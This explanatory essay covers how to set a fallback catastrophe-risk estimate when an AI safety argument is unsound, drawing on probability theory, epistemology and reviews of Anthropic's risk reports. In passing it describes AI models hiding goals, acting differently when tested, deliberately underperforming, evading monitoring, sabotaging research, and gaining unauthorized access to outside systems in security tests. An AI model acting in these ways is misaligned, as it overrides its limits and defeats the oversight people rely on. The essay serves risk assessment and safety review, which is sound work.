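# Choosing a fallback risk estimate when an AI safety argument fails

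## Why a failed safety argument leaves a number to be filled in

A safety argument is a reasoned case, with evidence, that an AI system's risk of causing a catastrophe is below a stated level. Unless a source defines it otherwise, a catastrophe is an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Developers, regulators and outside reviewers rely on safety arguments to decide whether a system should be released, restricted or withdrawn. Any such argument may contain a mistake, and a reader who doubts or rejects one still needs an estimate of the risk to make a decision. The fallback estimate is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is unsound. Several methods exist for choosing it, and their results can differ by orders of magnitude.

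Engineers call a structured, written safety argument a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and car makers and healthcare bodies were among those that adopted them later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Interest among AI developers dates mostly from 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

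In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes its case on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to undermine oversight without being caught. Claim 7 is that the company's threat modeling is sufficient, meaning that its list of ways to cause catastrophic harm omits nothing important. The conclusion that risk is low depends on both claims. If the models had stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, a possibility the report lists among its limitations, a clean record in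 testing would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### The formula and the risk floor

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) described this dependence in general terms in *Probing the Improbable*. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, might destroy the earth. They pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has calculated its probability given that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Careful authors can allow for the failure of one part of an argument, for instance by proving the same point in two ways, but they cannot fully allow for the failure of the whole argument, because that would take a further argument at a higher level.

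Let X stand for the catastrophe occurring, A for the argument being sound, and ¬A for its being unsound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

- P(X) is the overall probability of catastrophe, which is what a decision-maker wants to know.
- P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. It is the only one of these quantities that the argument itself supplies.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound.
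- P(¬A), the argument-failure probability, is 1 − P(A).
- P(X|¬A) is the fallback estimate.

This is the law of total probability. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the chance of catastrophe is the sum of its chances in the two cases, each weighted by how likely that case is.

Ord and colleagues worked through an example. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks very solid, and a reader sets the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if there is a flaw, and sets that probability at one in a thousand too. The sum is then:

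P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument fails. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the total would have barely changed, but doubling the fallback estimate would have nearly doubled it.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. The same reasoning applies to reports that call a catastrophe impossible. Such a report sets P(X|A) to zero, but P(X) can still be greater than zero.

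The risk floor follows in one step. The product P(X|A) × P(A) cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the sum smaller or leave it unchanged:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

In the example the floor is one in a million, and refining the one-in-a-billion figure cannot bring the total below that. The floor drops only if the argument becomes less likely to fail or the fallback estimate falls. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes failure less likely, because both arguments would have to fail. Ord and colleagues used the inequality to ask how small the two numbers would need to be for the collider to be worth running.

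The correction matters mainly when the argued risk is tiny. An extra 0.001 percentage points would change nobody's decision if the risk were already 10%, but it would double a risk of 0.001%.

Ord and colleagues considered P(X|¬A) the hardest term to estimate, and wrote that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it in the collider case. Analysts can at least use records of how often scientists and engineers make mistakes to estimate the probability that an argument fails. For the fallback, they must estimate how dangerous the world is if the best available analysis of the danger is wrong, possibly in a way that nobody has identified.

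Safety engineers have run into the same missing number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, separate the probability stated in a safety claim from the confidence that the supporting argument deserves. They compare that confidence to a weather forecaster's track record, which describes the forecasting rather than tomorrow's weather. They treat the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of these two quantities but don't specify the function. Two inputs are not enough under the total-probability formula, which also requires the probability that the system is safe if the argument fails. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, make the extra input explicit. For every link from a premise to a conclusion, their method requires an assessor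 to judge how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and how far to believe it if the premise is false. The assessor cannot complete the calculation without the second judgment.

### Doubted arguments and discarded arguments

The fallback matters more when an analyst discards the argument than when they only doubt it. A doubted argument stays in the calculation, and the fallback, P(X|¬A), is weighted by P(¬A). Discarding the argument sets P(¬A) to 1, so the term P(X|A) × P(A) drops to zero and the fallback becomes the whole estimate. If the fallback is one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million when P(¬A) is one in a thousand, about one in ten thousand when P(¬A) is one in ten, and one in a thousand when the argument is discarded.

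For AI systems, the doubt is unlikely to be as small as one in a thousand. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95), which they thought would be very hard to achieve. This result depends on multiplying the confidences together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend that as a general rule because it lowers the total in almost any long argument, though they keep it for some kinds of step. They agree, however, that even an argument that has survived every known challenge is not certain. If the doubt is 5%, the risk floor is a twentieth of the fallback, so people who disagree over whether the fallback is 0.1% or 10% will also disagree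 over whether the floor is one in 20,000 or one in 200.

Anthropic's August report shows how an overall risk rating can differ from the one the underlying argument supports, though it uses words instead of numbers. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". But according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low". In the formula, "very low" corresponds roughly to P(X|A) and "low" to P(X).

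Discarding an argument also doesn't mean rejecting its conclusion. Ord and colleagues call an argument sound when its theories and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. An argument that fails on any of these counts can still reach a true conclusion, for example when two errors cancel. Their example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which ran for five years on the strength of a flawed safety report. Part of the case for safety was that high-energy cosmic rays have been striking the earth, the moon and the stars for a very long time without destroying them. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the earth's survival would look the same to them whether such collisions were harmless or they had been lucky. After correcting for this, they still put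 the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion therefore stood even though the original argument was unsound, but the correction relied on a complex model of planet formation that could have flaws of its own.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but found several of the supporting subclaims weak. In another review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risks of automated research. That conclusion leaves open how large the risk is.

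The fallback therefore has to cover both the cases where the argument fails and the system is dangerous and the cases where the argument fails but the system is harmless anyway. Herd and colleagues build a related distinction into their arithmetic by recording disbelief in a claim separately from uncertainty about it. An older approach in safety engineering deliberately ignores the harmless cases. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who claims that a system's probability of failure is below y, with a remaining doubt x about the claim. They assume that the system is certain to fail if the claim is false, so the probability of failure is at most (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy. This has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula with the fallback set to 1. They note that an expert who can show that the claim is wrong by no more than some fixed factor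 could make milder assumptions, but that these are "harder to defend".

### Whether doubt could lower the estimate

Ord and colleagues argue that when P(X|A) is extremely low, a flaw in the argument suggests a higher risk, since practically any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher than P(X|A). One objection is that a flaw only makes the risk more uncertain, so the true figure might as easily be lower as higher. They accept this objection for an argument picked at random.

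Rearranging the formula makes the reply easier to check:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Doubt about a safety argument moves the risk estimate from the argued figure toward the fallback. If the argued figure is one in a billion, the estimate can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by far more. With a one-in-a-thousand doubt, a fallback of zero lowers the estimate by only a tenth of a percent, to 0.999 in a billion, while a fallback of one in a thousand raises it about a thousandfold. When an argument concludes that an event is almost certain, doubt lowers the probability.

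For an argued risk such as 5%, a reasonable fallback could be higher or lower, and the reply of Ord and colleagues no longer settles which. This is a practical difficulty with AI safety arguments because their conclusions are often put in words such as "very low", and a reader has to decide what number those words stand for before working out whether doubt should raise or lower it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

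The same reasoning applies to election forecasts. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander imagines that FiveThirtyEight builds a model that gives the incumbent better than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and that a reader has no other information. Alexander's own confidence would be far lower, because political scientists build models with no relation to reality, programmers leave bugs in their code, and website staff attach the numbers to the wrong candidates, all more often than once in a billion times. The starting point before any model was 50%, and only strong information justifies moving far from it. A possible flaw weakens that information and so pulls the estimate back towards 50%, even though a bug could also have hidden an even better chance for the incumbent. If a reader gives the model a 1% chance of being worthless, the incumbent's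 chance of losing is at least 1% of 50%, or one in 200.

Alexander tests the reply on a person who hallucinates an angel announcing the same odds. Nobody would accept the angel's figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. The reply does hold for a lottery with a billion players. Bob, one of the players, has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and suspecting that the draw is rigged does not change this, because there is no more reason to think it is rigged for him than for anyone else. One in a billion was already the starting estimate, so the fallback equals the argued figure and the difference in the rearranged formula is zero. Alexander also offers a rule of thumb that an argument deserving 99% trust can reduce the probability of its target by at most a factor of a hundred. This is the same risk floor, assuming the fallback is whatever one believed before hearing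 the argument.

Even in the election example, the fallback is open to dispute. Alexander concedes in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win around 90% of the time. A reader who falls back on that rate, with the same 1% doubt, would put the chance of losing at no less than one in 1,000, instead of one in 200.

An analyst estimating catastrophic risk from AI has more fallbacks to choose from. One is the pre-argument estimate, the probability of catastrophe held before anyone made the safety argument. Another is an ignorance prior, which comes from a formal rule meant to express having no relevant information. The worst-case fallback treats catastrophe as certain if the argument is unsound, as Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright did with system failure. The analyst can also use a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a reference class of past cases the analyst judges similar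 to the present one. Survey estimates are also available from AI experts and from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions.

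## Establishing what failed and what evidence survives

Before comparing these sources, an analyst needs to know what the failed argument covered, which part failed, and what evidence about the risk does not depend on that part. This surviving evidence can lower the fallback estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending mostly on the kind of failure.

### What the argument covered

A fallback estimate has to concern the same event, systems and period as the argument it replaces, and these are not always easy to identify. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and set no threshold of deaths. The report's section on sabotage concerns an earlier event, in which an AI model tampers with an organization's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe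 more likely. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Someone who rejected the sabotage rating and substituted an estimate of the total chance of catastrophe would be estimating the risk of a different event.

The February section on automated research and development (R&D) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models, but not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The August report describes the situation as of July 15, 2026, mainly for Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal system called Model 2. Applying either rating to a later model extends the argument beyond its scope, but doesn't show that the argument was flawed. Anthropic also distinguishes the risk its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

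The period is the vaguest of the three. Anthropic called the R&D risk low "for the time being", and the staff survey behind that judgment covered the next three months. A fallback estimate stated per decade, or for all AI systems together, needs rescaling before it can replace such a rating.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues look for flaws separately in an argument's theory, model and calculations. In an estimate of the chance that an asteroid will hit the earth, the theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies the theory to the asteroid, using its observed position, speed and mass, and includes choices such as whether to allow for the pull of other planets. The calculations derive a probability from the model. A theory or model only needs to be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires, even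 if it isn't exactly true. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for the orbits of electrons.

If T stands for adequate theories, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The last term is independent of the others because people make calculation errors at the same rate whether or not their model is good. With invented values of 99% for the theory, 90% for the model and 99.9% for the calculations, the argument has an 89% chance of being sound, and the model accounts for most of the doubt.

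Calculation errors are the only kind for which Ord and colleagues could find much data. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. Ord and colleagues considered one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk assessments. Such errors are often easy to fix, because someone can redo the sum with the same model and data. The analyst can then use the corrected figure and needs no fallback. Small errors can still have large consequences. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

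Rechecking the arithmetic behind a risk estimate will not reveal that the risk model left something out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on chats with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 report listed such filters among its safeguards and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

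### METR's review of the automated-research argument

All three kinds of flaw appear in the February argument about automated R&D. Anthropic worried that AI models able to do most research themselves could speed up a field such as weapons development or AI itself enough to upset the balance of power, or could cause enormous harm if they had dangerous goals. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic understands that field best and treated it as an early indicator for the others. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe by this route was very low.

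Anthropic's own tests no longer gave much support to the claim about AI research. Opus 4.6 reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal test suite. In another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The main evidence was therefore a survey in which 16 technical staff said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

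METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The most serious problem with the survey was its answer scale. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting staff write in any percentage.

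There were other reasons to distrust the answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted the five people whose initial answers implied more risk to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges, and nobody questioned the staff whose answers implied low risk. Having run randomized trials on software developers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

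One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as negative, as METR noted in its original review. In Ord and colleagues' terms this is a calculation error, and correcting it changes the result from sixteen out of sixteen to fifteen. The coarse answer scale is a fault in the model, and correcting it would take a new survey because this one could not measure what the argument depended on.

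METR's remaining objections are more theoretical. Anthropic had assumed that a model is dangerous in this way only if it can fully automate research. METR replied that AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while people still set the overall direction, and that progress might then speed up enough to create the same risks. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but it wanted an explicit argument and lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to supply one. It marked its view "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

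METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have rejected that conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it had other evidence. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, including estimates of how long a software task the model can complete. The public had also used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately given METR more details, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

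### Deployment history as a second argument

METR's approach keeps what is known about the particular model, which a fallback drawn from other cases would lose. But the deployment record supports a low estimate only if two assumptions hold. The first is that if Opus 4.6 could automate a field of research, some user would have made it do so within a few months. The second is that the rest of the world would have heard about it. Either assumption could be wrong, so METR's replacement argument also needs to be checked.

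The new argument is fairly strong on full automation, because many users had commercial reasons to try it and a company that had automated a science would struggle to hide the results for long. The argument is weaker against METR's objection that partial automation could also be dangerous. A laboratory whose research had sped up severalfold under human direction might attract no public reports, especially if it wanted to keep its lead. METR's evaluations help here because they measure what the model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way.

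The deployment record had a smaller role in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. Anthropic had rested its case on four general claims about Opus 4.6:

- Its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals that it would pursue consistently.
- An assessment of its behavior had found no evidence of such goals.
- It was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
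- Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

METR agreed or mostly agreed with every claim except the one about hiding, on which it was "uncertain". It worried that the model might behave differently when it recognized a test, and it knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. Anthropic again relied mainly on a small employee survey as evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR still accepted the overall rating, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability.

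The absence of public reports is weaker evidence against sabotage than against automated research. A user who automates a science has made something valuable and will probably sell or publish it. A model that slipped a weakness into code, or distorted the results of safety research, would leave little for the public to notice, and the harm might come much later. Several of the routes to harm that Anthropic considered also involve its internal work, which outsiders can't observe. In general, a lack of reported incidents is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have caused an incident that somebody noticed.

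Later events showed that incidents can take months to come to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In each case the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. The fourth happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but the search missed the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic found it in August while assembling material to share with METR.

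When METR wrote its March review, an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system and nobody had noticed. This doesn't contradict what METR wrote, because METR was writing about public deployment and the tests ran without the released model's safeguards. But Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident even though it had the transcripts all along, and the public had far less information. After the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The record is now much better evidence than it was in March. However, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on the reliability of the models under investigation.

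The fallback for Opus 4.6 can therefore be low, but not as low as the deployment argument would imply if it were certain to be sound. That argument could also fail, so the analyst needs another fallback. The analyst must keep adding fallbacks until one doesn't rest on an argument about this system, such as an estimate made before any testing or one based on similar technologies.

### Claims that depend on the same assumption

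A second argument is most useful when it would not fail for the same reason as the first. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If half of each argument's chance of failing instead comes from one shared assumption, both fail slightly more than 5% of the time. METR's evaluations don't depend on the opinions of Anthropic's staff, so a badly designed staff survey does not affect them. But both would understate the risk if the model were deliberately performing below its ability.

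Much of the case in Anthropic's August report rests on one such assumption, Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a guide to the report, explains that Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

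Claim 1 affects most of these factors, although it is not one of them. Without it, Anthropic could not treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that misalignment is rare. Anthropic also expects its monitoring to catch harmful actions before they cause a catastrophe, and a model that could evade the monitoring would undermine that expectation.

In an invented example, each of the three factors is 1 in 10 if Claim 1 is true and 1 in 2 if it is false, with the harm expressed as a probability of catastrophe. The product is 1 in 1,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 8 if it is false, which is 125 times as large. Even if Claim 1 has only a 5% chance of being false, the total risk is about 0.7%, and nearly 90% of that comes from the case where it is false.

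Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, despite doubts about the evidence for it, but rejects Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. Such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so there would be little reason to expect the safeguards to stop it. The right way to judge a fallback is to consider how well each safeguard would work if the argument had failed, as Mowshowitz does here.

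Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" was a general adjustment for uncertainty, not a response to the failure of any particular claim. METR, by contrast, responded to the weak survey in February by identifying what the survey had failed to establish and looking for other evidence on that point. A general adjustment is sensible when nobody knows which claim is weakest, and Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating. But it doesn't show how high the risk would be if Claim 1 were false, and one step on a verbal scale is probably too little for that case.

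If Claim 1 did fail, barriers that work without anyone detecting bad intentions, such as limits on which computers a model can reach, would keep more of their value than test results or monitoring logs. These barriers can still fail for ordinary reasons, as the misconfigured security tests showed.

How much an outside review adds to the surviving evidence depends on what the reviewers saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the August report itself and called their review "relatively lightweight". A review of that kind can expose bad reasoning, but it brings little new evidence about the models. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in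 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The older tests were of little help by then, and Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability.

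Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review of its misalignment section and of the earlier review of automated R&D. A company with a veto could let only favorable reviews appear, which matters to anyone counting them as evidence. METR reported no redactions from either review. During the earlier one, Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that the work was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review had followed.

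### How the kind of failure sets the fallback

The fallback is an average over the different ways in which the argument might be unsound. Call each of these a failure mode. If the modes do not overlap and together cover every possibility, then:

P(X|¬A) = the sum, over all modes, of P(mode|¬A) × P(X|mode)

P(mode|¬A) is the probability that this failure mode is responsible, given that the argument is unsound. P(X|mode) is the probability of catastrophe if that mode is responsible. An argument with several flaws can be classified under the most serious one to avoid double counting.

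In an invented case, a reviewer has decided that a safety argument is unsound but doesn't yet know why. The reviewer considers three possibilities:

| Failure mode | P(mode\|¬A) | P(X\|mode) | Contribution to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Missing data | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |
| False claim about capability | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.5% |

The fallback risk estimate is 4.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from the least likely failure mode. A reviewer who considered only the most likely one would estimate 1%.

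The middle column depends on how much evidence survives each kind of failure. A harmless slip, such as the miscounted survey answer, leaves nearly all the evidence intact. Missing data leaves a gap, but the rest of the case still counts. A false claim about capability can also undermine the test results and monitoring records, as it would if Anthropic's models had strong covert capabilities. The reviewer then has much less reason to think the system is safe.

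If the reviewer finds the flaw, the fallback is no longer the average but the risk in a single row, which is 1%, 3% or 30%. Because that range is thirtyfold, it is worth investigating the failure before using a general-purpose estimate. If an investigation isn't possible, the reviewer should concentrate on the capability row. Raising its probability from 10% to 20%, and lowering that of harmless slips by the same amount, increases the fallback from 4.5% to 7.4%, whereas doubling the risk attached to harmless slips increases it only to 5.1%.

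Ruling out harmless slips can make an argument much less likely to be unsound while barely lowering the risk floor. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, divided among the modes as in the table. The risk floor is then 20% of the 4.5% fallback, or 0.9%. If the reviewer checks the arithmetic and rules out every harmless slip, the chance that the argument is unsound falls to about 9%. The remaining failures are the more dangerous ones, so the fallback rises to 9.75% and the floor falls only from 0.90% to 0.89%.

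A flaw in one experiment can also suggest flaws in others. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at hidden side tasks than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the company's other experiments. In the table, a discovery like this would lower the risk for one mode while raising the probability of the others.

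Any list of failure modes may be incomplete, so a careful reviewer adds a row for flaws that nobody has thought of. The reviewer might estimate the probability of such a flaw from how often unexpected flaws have turned up in similar arguments. The risk estimate for that row has to come from outside the argument, because a reviewer who can't describe the flaw can't tell which of the argument's evidence would still hold.

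## Returning to the estimate held before the argument

When a safety argument fails, an analyst can return to the estimate held before the argument, since that estimate does not depend on it. This rule, simple reversion, usually gives too low a risk estimate for safety arguments. Suppose an analyst puts the risk from a system at 5%, reads an argument that it is only 0.1%, and later learns that the argument is worthless. Simple reversion puts the estimate back at 5%, on the grounds that a worthless argument gives no reason to believe anything. Scott Alexander applied the same rule to the election model, where doubt pulled the estimate back towards 50%.

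### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

The philosophical basis for simple reversion is work on inferences that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses the word "defeater" for new information that should make someone withdraw such a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises do not support the conclusion in the present circumstances, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

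In Pollock's example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some swans are not white, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, whom they consider very reliable, then tells them that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts their reason for believing Herbert's claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. On Pollock's account, the person should now go back to thinking that all swans are white.

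METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey was undercutting in this sense. The coarse answer scale was a reason to distrust the survey, but not a reason to think that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. If METR had found the model automating a field of research, that would have rebutted the claim that it couldn't. Simple reversion is meant only for undercutting. A rebuttal is itself evidence of danger, so it should raise the estimate above where it stood before the argument.

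Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, set out the same idea in terms of probability, quoting the philosopher Richard Swinburne. If S is the claim that a system is safe, E the evidence for it and D an undercutting discovery, then:

P(S|E and D) ≈ P(S)

The sign is "approximately equal" because learning E and D together can leave someone slightly more or less confident than before. In their example, a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on a conveyor belt and concludes that they are red. An employee then mentions that red lights are shining on the widgets. The visitor's confidence that they are red should fall back to roughly where it was before looking.

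Baker-Hytch and Benton think this picture is a seriously flawed account of how people lose knowledge. If the visitor's evidence includes the fact that the widgets are red, that fact has probability 1, and no information about the lighting can lower it. If the evidence is only that the widgets look red, it cannot favor "they are red" over "they are not red but look red", because the second hypothesis guarantees that they look red.

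The objection matters less here because a risk analyst needs a probability, not knowledge, but it has two practical consequences. First, when a model fails a test of some dangerous ability, the analyst should record that result, not that the model lacks the ability. Otherwise the false claim that it lacks the ability may stay in the calculation after someone discredits the test. Second, a clean test result only counts against the possibility that the system is dangerous in a way the test might have detected. It cannot make "safe" more likely relative to "dangerous but able to produce a clean result".

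### Setting aside the disputed reasoning

An analyst returning to an earlier estimate has to judge how serious the argument's flaw is without relying on the flawed reasoning. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a similar principle, which he calls Independence. It says that people who learn that someone disagrees with them should decide how much weight to give that person's opinion without relying on the reasoning behind their own.

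His standard example is splitting a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their equal shares, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably use the $43 answer as evidence that the other made a mistake. Each should become about equally confident in the two figures. Suppose a developer believes its model can't automate research, mainly because of a staff survey. The developer would make the same mistake if it used that belief to dismiss a flaw in the survey.

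*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) distinguishes ordinary undercutting from evidence that one's own judgment is unreliable. In its example, a juror is confident, on strong evidence, that Jocko is a murderer. If the juror learns that Jocko has an identical twin, they can weigh the total evidence in the usual way, and it no longer points to Jocko. If they learn instead that someone has slipped them a drug that distorts their judgment of explanations, the evidence against Jocko is as strong as before, but they still have to become less confident by "bracketing" reasons that may be good. A broken test is like the twin, while a discovery that the reviewers habitually excuse worrying results is like the drug, because it casts doubt on how they weighed every piece of evidence.

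Discarding everything the failed argument mentioned would be a mistake. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, recommends setting aside the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion but keeping the evidence itself. Suppose two diners disagree over a bill, and one knows that the other is bad at sums involving sevens. That diner may take into account that the bill contains three sevens, even though this fact comes from the disputed bill.

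The same paper describes a case where the right correction is to raise the estimate rather than return to the starting point. Someone hoping to go hiking reads the weather data and puts the chance of rain at 50%, then learns that they tend to be too optimistic about the weather. Their estimate should now be higher than 50%. A safety team that learns it tends to underestimate risk should likewise raise its current estimate. It may also need to raise the estimate it held before the argument, because the same optimistic people produced it.

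Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that Independence is false. In his main counterexample, a tenant knows that a former occupant, Adams, has moved out. Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, believes that Adams still lives there because letters keep arriving in that name. The tenant can surely dismiss Priscilla's opinion by pointing out who actually lives in the apartment, but Independence rules this out because it was the tenant's original reason for disagreeing with her. A defender could let the tenant cite having more evidence than Priscilla, but Lord finds it bizarre that someone could cite having better evidence but not the evidence itself. He finds no uncontroversial counterexample to a narrower principle that covers only people with the same evidence and equal reliability, though he doubts that one too.

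Lord's case is a good reason to let a developer answer an outside critic with data the critic hasn't seen. It doesn't help an analyst who has found a flaw in their own argument. Priscilla has given the tenant no reason to doubt who lives in the apartment, whereas the analyst has reason to distrust a specific step and can't use that step to show that the flaw is harmless.

### Why the earlier estimate is usually too low

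Returning to the earlier estimate understates the risk, because that estimate already allowed for the possibility that the reassuring argument would turn out to be sound. An analyst's estimate of 5%, for example, averages over cases in which the argument holds up and cases in which it doesn't. Learning that the argument is unsound removes the safer cases, so the estimate should rise above 5%.

The total-probability formula, solved for the fallback, gives the size of the correction:

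P(X|¬A) = [P(X) − P(X|A) × P(A)] / P(¬A)

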